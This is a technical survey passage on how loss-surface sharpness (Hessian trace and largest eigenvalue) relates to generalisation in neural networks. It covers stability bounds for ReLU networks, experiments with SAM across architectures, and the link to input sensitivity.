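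The bound must include the weight norm to be true. In a network with a normalisation layer after every layer of weights, multiplying all the weights by 10 divides the trace by 100 and leaves the predictions unchanged. Repeating this rescaling would push a bound based on the trace alone to zero for any network that fits its training data, even one trained on random labels. The product of the trace and ‖w‖² stays the same, as does the spherical sharpness of Lyu and colleagues. But the product can change in a ReLU network when we multiply one layer's weights by a number and divide the next layer's by the same number. In the two-weight example, going from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but makes the noise and norm terms together about 14 times as large.

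Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound that doesn't require the trained weights. They construct a small transformer that computes a sum of ω parities, each of which depends on whether D chosen bits contain an even number of ones, and prove that its Hessian trace grows no faster than ωD³. The bound applies to any trained network that fits the training data and whose trace (averaged over weight noise) and weight norm are no larger than those of the constructed one. In their experiments, both quantities were about 100 times smaller in the trained networks. For ten parities of two bits each on 20-bit inputs, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples if the change in the Hessian under noise is measured, and at about two billion if the change is estimated purely mathematically.

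### Bending in networks with one input

For small ReLU networks, λ_max limits the learned function directly, however many weights the network has. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, study networks with one input, one hidden layer and one output:

f(x) = v₁·max(w₁x + b₁, 0) + v₂·max(w₂x + b₂, 0) + … + c.

The graph of f is a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. At the kink of unit i, the slope changes by |vᵢwᵢ|. The total bending is the sum of the sizes of these changes, so a function whose slope goes from 0 to 2 and then to −1 has a total bending of 5.

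Mulayoff and colleagues measure a function's weighted bending by multiplying the size of the slope change at each kink by a weight g, which depends on where the kink lies, and adding the results. They prove that if the network fits its training data exactly, with half the squared error as the loss, the weighted bending is at most (λ_max − 1)/2. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where λ_max is at most 2/η, so the weighted bending of the function it finds is at most 1/η − 1/2. A higher learning rate therefore lowers the limit on how much the function can bend.

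The weight g is largest in the middle of the data. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is about 0.14 at x = 0, 0.020 at x = 0.5 and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. With λ_max = 20, the weighted bending is at most 9.5, so a single kink can change the slope by up to 68 at x = 0, 486 at x = 0.5 and about 55,000 at x = 0.9. λ_max restricts the function very little near the edge of the data and not at all outside it.

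#### The proof

The proof uses a direction in weight space along which the loss must curve. When the network fits every example, the Hessian is the average of JJᵀ over the examples, where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is then at least the squared length of the average J.

The output constant c contributes exactly 1 to this squared length. Suppose unit i is active on a share P of the examples, and that these have an average value m and lie at an average distance D from the kink. The unit's entries in the average J are PD|wᵢ| for its outgoing weight, Pmvᵢ for its incoming weight and Pvᵢ for its bias (up to sign). Their squares add up to

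P²D²wᵢ² + P²(1 + m²)vᵢ².

Because s² + t² ≥ 2st, this sum is at least 2|vᵢwᵢ| × P²D√(1 + m²). The weight g is the smaller of the two values of P²D√(1 + m²) computed from the examples on each side of the kink. Summing over the units gives λ_max ≥ 1 + 2 × (weighted bending).

The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to this argument. Rescaling a unit changes vᵢ and wᵢ but not their product, so the inequality holds for every rescaled copy of the network. Rescaling therefore cannot make a network flat if the function it computes is strongly bent.

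#### From bending to test error

The limit on bending assumes an exact fit, which is a poor model of training on noisy labels, and it is not itself a result about test error. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. If the network doesn't fit exactly, the Hessian has a second part that depends on the remaining errors. They show that this part loosens the limit on weighted bending by at most x_max√(2L), where L is the training loss and x_max is the size of the largest input (or 1, if that is larger). For λ_max = 20, inputs between −1 and 1 and a mean squared error of 1 (so L = 1/2), the limit rises from 9.5 to 10.5.

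They then restrict attention to the middle of the data, where g is not too small. For evenly spread inputs, this can be the middle two thirds. The bound on the generalisation gap there follows in three steps:

1. Since g is not too small, the limit on weighted bending also limits the ordinary bending.
2. A finite list of functions then comes within ε of every function the network could have learned. The logarithm of the list's length grows like ε^(−1/2).
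3. For the worst function on the list, the training and test errors differ by at most about the square root of that logarithm divided by n, which is ε^(−1/4) × n^(−1/2). Replacing the learned function by its neighbour on the list costs another ε.

The best choice is ε = n^(−2/5), so the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 32 times as many examples, the bound falls to a quarter of its value. It does not depend explicitly on the number of hidden units, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound based on λ_max grows with the number of weights.

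Qiao and colleagues also bound the network's squared distance from the true function, assuming that this function bends only a limited amount and that the network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. The squared distance shrinks like n^(−4/5), close to the best rate that any method can achieve. Kernel methods can do no better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case.

In this setting, memorising noise requires a very large λ_max. Suppose the n inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise of size σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart, so a function through all the labels has slopes on the order of σn. Its slope also changes by about that much at the majority of the n points. Its total bending is therefore on the order of σn², and λ_max must be at least that large. With ten times as many examples, this minimum is a hundred times larger.

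A lower λ_max is not always better, even in this setting. If the learning rate is too high, the functions that satisfy the limit on bending are too straight to follow the true one. When Qiao and colleagues varied the learning rate, the error against the true function was U-shaped, as was the test loss in some experiments by Matveev and colleagues. The n^(−4/5) result also requires gradient descent to reach a solution that fits the labels well enough, which Qiao and colleagues observed in their experiments but did not prove.

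### Many inputs

With one input, a unit that switches on in the middle of the data is active on every example to one side. With several inputs, a unit's boundary is a plane, which can cut off a small region at the edge of the data containing only a few examples. A unit active only in that region has little effect on λ_max, even if its weights are large.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the limit on bending to networks that have many inputs and fit their data exactly. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) dropped the exact-fit requirement and worked out what the limit implies for test error. It assumes inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. For a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre,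 the weight g shrinks like (1 − t)^(k+2) as t approaches 1. At t = 0.8, this factor is 0.008 for k = 1 and about 0.000000004 for k = 10.

The generalisation gap of networks with λ_max at most 2/η still goes to zero as n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2k+2)). Liang and colleagues also prove that no guarantee covering all these networks can improve on n^(−2/(k+1)). For networks with small weights, such as those that minimise the loss plus a weight-decay penalty, the rate is about n^(−1/4) regardless of the number of inputs. The table shows how many times more examples it takes to halve the gap at each rate.

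| Inputs | Proved guarantee from low λ_max | Best possible guarantee from low λ_max | Guarantee from small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 million | 45 | 16 |
| 50 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 47 million | 16 |

The second and third columns differ widely, so it is uncertain how much is lost by relying on λ_max. But with 50 inputs, even the best possible guarantee has no practical use.

The proof of the lower limit relies on a high-dimensional ball having room for a huge number of separate caps. A network can place one unit on each cap and give it large weights while keeping λ_max low. Gradient descent found a similar solution when Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten inputs, where the labels were a linear function plus noise of variance 1. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, λ_max stayed around 2.2, not far above the minimum of 1 that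 the output constant imposes. Each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples, and its weights stayed large. The network's mean squared distance from the true function was 1.105, so it had fitted the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the distance was 0.055.

This counterexample shows that a low λ_max is not enough for good generalisation. Unlike the hand-built counterexamples, it came from ordinary training. The loss is squared error, so overconfidence can't explain it.

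### Data that planes can cut apart

Real data are not spread evenly over a ball. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, show that the strength of the guarantee depends on how easily planes can separate small groups from the rest of the data. They measure how central a point is by its half-space depth, the smallest share of the data that any plane through the point leaves on one side. If a unit's boundary passes through a point of depth 0.2, at least 20% of the data lie on each side of it, so λ_max limits the unit's weights. Near points with a depth close to zero, λ_max barely limits the weights.

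The worst case is data on the surface of a sphere, where every point has depth zero. For any n different inputs of length 1 and any labels between −1 and 1, there is a network with at most n hidden units that fits every label and has a λ_max of at most 1 + 3/n. With 1,000 examples, this bound is 1.003, even if the labels are pure noise.

The construction gives each example its own unit, whose boundary separates that example from all the others. The unit's activity on that example is |y|, where y is the label, and its outgoing weight is 1 or −1. The outgoing weight then contributes y² to the squared gradient for the example, and the incoming weights and the unit's bias contribute 1 each, for a total of at most 3. Because no two examples share a unit, these gradients add at most 3/n to λ_max, and the output constant adds at most 1.

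If the hidden units have no biases, every boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, so no unit can isolate an example in this way. For data spread evenly over the sphere, a guarantee of about n^(−1/4) then holds again, which agrees with the earlier *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023).

Data with simple structure are harder to separate. If the inputs lie on a collection of m-dimensional balls, the gap shrinks at a rate of at least n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the input dimension. In an experiment with 50-dimensional inputs and noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere had a mean squared error of 1.02 relative to the true function, compared with 0.07 for a network trained the same way on points from 20 lines. Another experiment used the same target function for networks trained on 30,000 MNIST digits and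 on 30,000 random Gaussian inputs. The network trained on random inputs soon fitted the noise, while the one trained on digits resisted fitting it for tens of thousands of steps.

λ_max may be more informative for natural images than the results for balls and spheres suggest, but the theorems don't establish this because they cover only networks with one hidden layer, squared-error loss and data lying on flat pieces. The paper also raises the question of whether convolutional networks generalise well because each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, which makes single examples harder to isolate.

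### One task, different architectures

A small change to the architecture can decide whether flat solutions generalise. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using the task from Harwani's hand-built example, in which the label is the product of the first two numbers in a list of 1s and −1s. The networks again have one hidden layer of ReLU units and are trained with squared-error loss. The experiments used lists of 30 numbers and 100 training examples.

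Sharpness here means the Hessian trace, not λ_max. To find flat solutions, Wen and colleagues trained with SAM on one example at a time, the version of SAM that favours a low trace. The table compares four architectures.

| Architecture | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
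| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without biases, a ReLU unit that is active on an input x is inactive on −x, so it responds to at most half of all possible inputs. It can't be used to fit one training example alone. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest solutions of such networks have small weights, and that their test error is at most about k/n for k-dimensional inputs and n training examples, up to logarithmic factors.

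In a network with biases, a unit can be active on a single training example, and the memorising and generalising networks have the same Hessian trace, as in Harwani's example. Wen and colleagues prove that no network that fits the training data exactly has a lower trace. When each input is a list of 30 numbers, this minimum is 4√31, or about 22.3. With 100 training examples, the memorising network fails on all but about one in ten million possible inputs.

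In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a much lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new inputs. SAM's test performance began to worsen after 4,000 epochs. The same happened when the researchers replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it.

Simplified batch normalisation divides each unit's activity by its typical size over the training set. With this normalisation, the proof that flat solutions generalise needs a special training set, but training with SAM succeeded without one. The four largest units in the SAM-trained network had learned to use almost only the first two input numbers. In one of them, the weights on these two were 18.581 and −18.582, while the vector of weights on the other 28 had length 0.02.

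Simplified layer normalisation divides the vector of hidden activations for each input by its length. Here too, memorising solutions are among the flattest, yet SAM generalised almost perfectly. SAM could lower the trace just by growing the first layer's weights, but it also generalised when Wen and colleagues prevented this. Some other property of SAM must have led it to a solution that generalises, but they don't identify it.

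### When λ_max tracks sensitivity to the input

In many of these results, λ_max matters because it limits how quickly the learned function can change between training examples. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) traces this link to the first layer, where the weights multiply the input. Let the layer compute Wx, and let s be the gradient of the network's output with respect to Wx. The output's gradient with respect to W has length ‖s‖‖x‖, and its gradient with respect to x is Wᵀs. So if the output responds weakly to W, it also responds weakly to x, provided that W is not large and x is not small.

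MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, use the network's sensitivity to its input to explain when λ_max predicts the generalisation gap. They measure this sensitivity by the Jacobian norm, the most that the outputs can change per unit of change in the input. Sensitivity limits test error because, if a new input lies within distance r of a training example that the network fits, the error on the new input is at most r times the sum of the network's steepest slope and the true function's steepest slope. The theorem estimates the network's steepest slope from the Jacobian norm at the training examples, plus a term for how much the Jacobian varies around them.

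The distance r shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows if the data have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving r takes about a thousand times as many examples. MacDonald and colleagues did not compute their bound for a real network.

One conjecture is that λ_max and the Jacobian norm usually rise and fall together, though three things can break the link. The two-weight network abx shows how the link can break. Its Jacobian with respect to the input x is ab. If the loss has curvature κ with respect to the output, then λ_max at an exact fit is κx²(a² + b²), which can change while ab stays fixed.

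- *Confidence.* With cross-entropy loss, κ is the factor p(1 − p), so growing confidence can lower λ_max even if ab rises.
- *The scale of the inputs.* If we divide x by 10, ab has to be ten times as large to give the same output. With a = b, λ_max falls to a tenth while the sensitivity rises tenfold.
- *The first layer.* The Jacobians of the later layers enter the formula for λ_max, but the first layer's does not. With b = 1 and a falling from 0.2 to 0.1, the sensitivity halves, but λ_max falls by only 3%.

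MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured λ_max, the Jacobian norm and the gap between training and test loss. With weight decay fixed, higher learning rates usually lowered all three. Larger batches usually raised all three, at least at the smaller learning rates. In these sweeps, λ_max looks like a good predictor of the gap.

Adding weight decay reversed the relationship between λ_max and the generalisation gap. Without it, ResNet-18 ended training with almost no training loss and a λ_max near zero, but a relatively large Jacobian norm and generalisation gap. Weight decay keeps λ_max higher by limiting the network's confidence, as Granziol argued, but it also shrinks the weights, which lowers the Jacobian norm.

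The team also varied the strength of label smoothing (training towards less than full certainty), data augmentation, mixup and SAM. All four lowered the Jacobian norm, at least at first, but only SAM lowered λ_max. The Jacobian norm tracked the gap much better than λ_max did. A researcher who varied only SAM's radius would therefore find a relationship between λ_max and the gap, but one who varied augmentation would not.

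The account relies on a conjectured link between λ_max and the Jacobian norm, which allows three possible exceptions and so is easy to fit to results after the fact. The Jacobian norm also failed to track the generalisation gap in one sweep, where larger batches at the highest learning rate lowered the norm in ResNet-18 while the gap grew. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian varied more between training examples there, but they did not measure this. Nor has anyone shown that the account covers the large-batch networks of Kaur and colleagues, whose λ_max fell as the learning rate rose and whose accuracy levelled off. For the account to hold there, the Jacobian norm would have to stop falling while λ_max kept falling.

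The same idea suggests a cause of progressive sharpening, which Cohen and colleagues left unexplained. Two nearby training examples with different labels force the function to be steep somewhere between them, so the Jacobian norm has to grow as the network fits its data, and λ_max usually grows with it. Label smoothing moves the targets closer together, and in a VGG-11 trained by gradient descent, more smoothing led to less growth in both the Jacobian norm and λ_max.

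Depth also changes λ_max without changing sensitivity, because the formula for λ_max adds up a contribution from every layer. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, prove this for linear networks with squared-error loss. If there are more examples than inputs, and no input is a linear combination of the others, every minimum computes the same function at any depth. For a single input with variance 1 and a true slope of 1, the lowest possible λ_max is 2L for a network with L layers, which is 4 for two layers and 40 for twenty. Marion and Chizat also prove that gradient descent with very small steps, from suitable starting weights, reaches a λ_max within a constant factor of the lowest possible value, and that the factor does not depend on depth. Trained networks of very different depths can therefore differ widely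 in λ_max and have the same test error.
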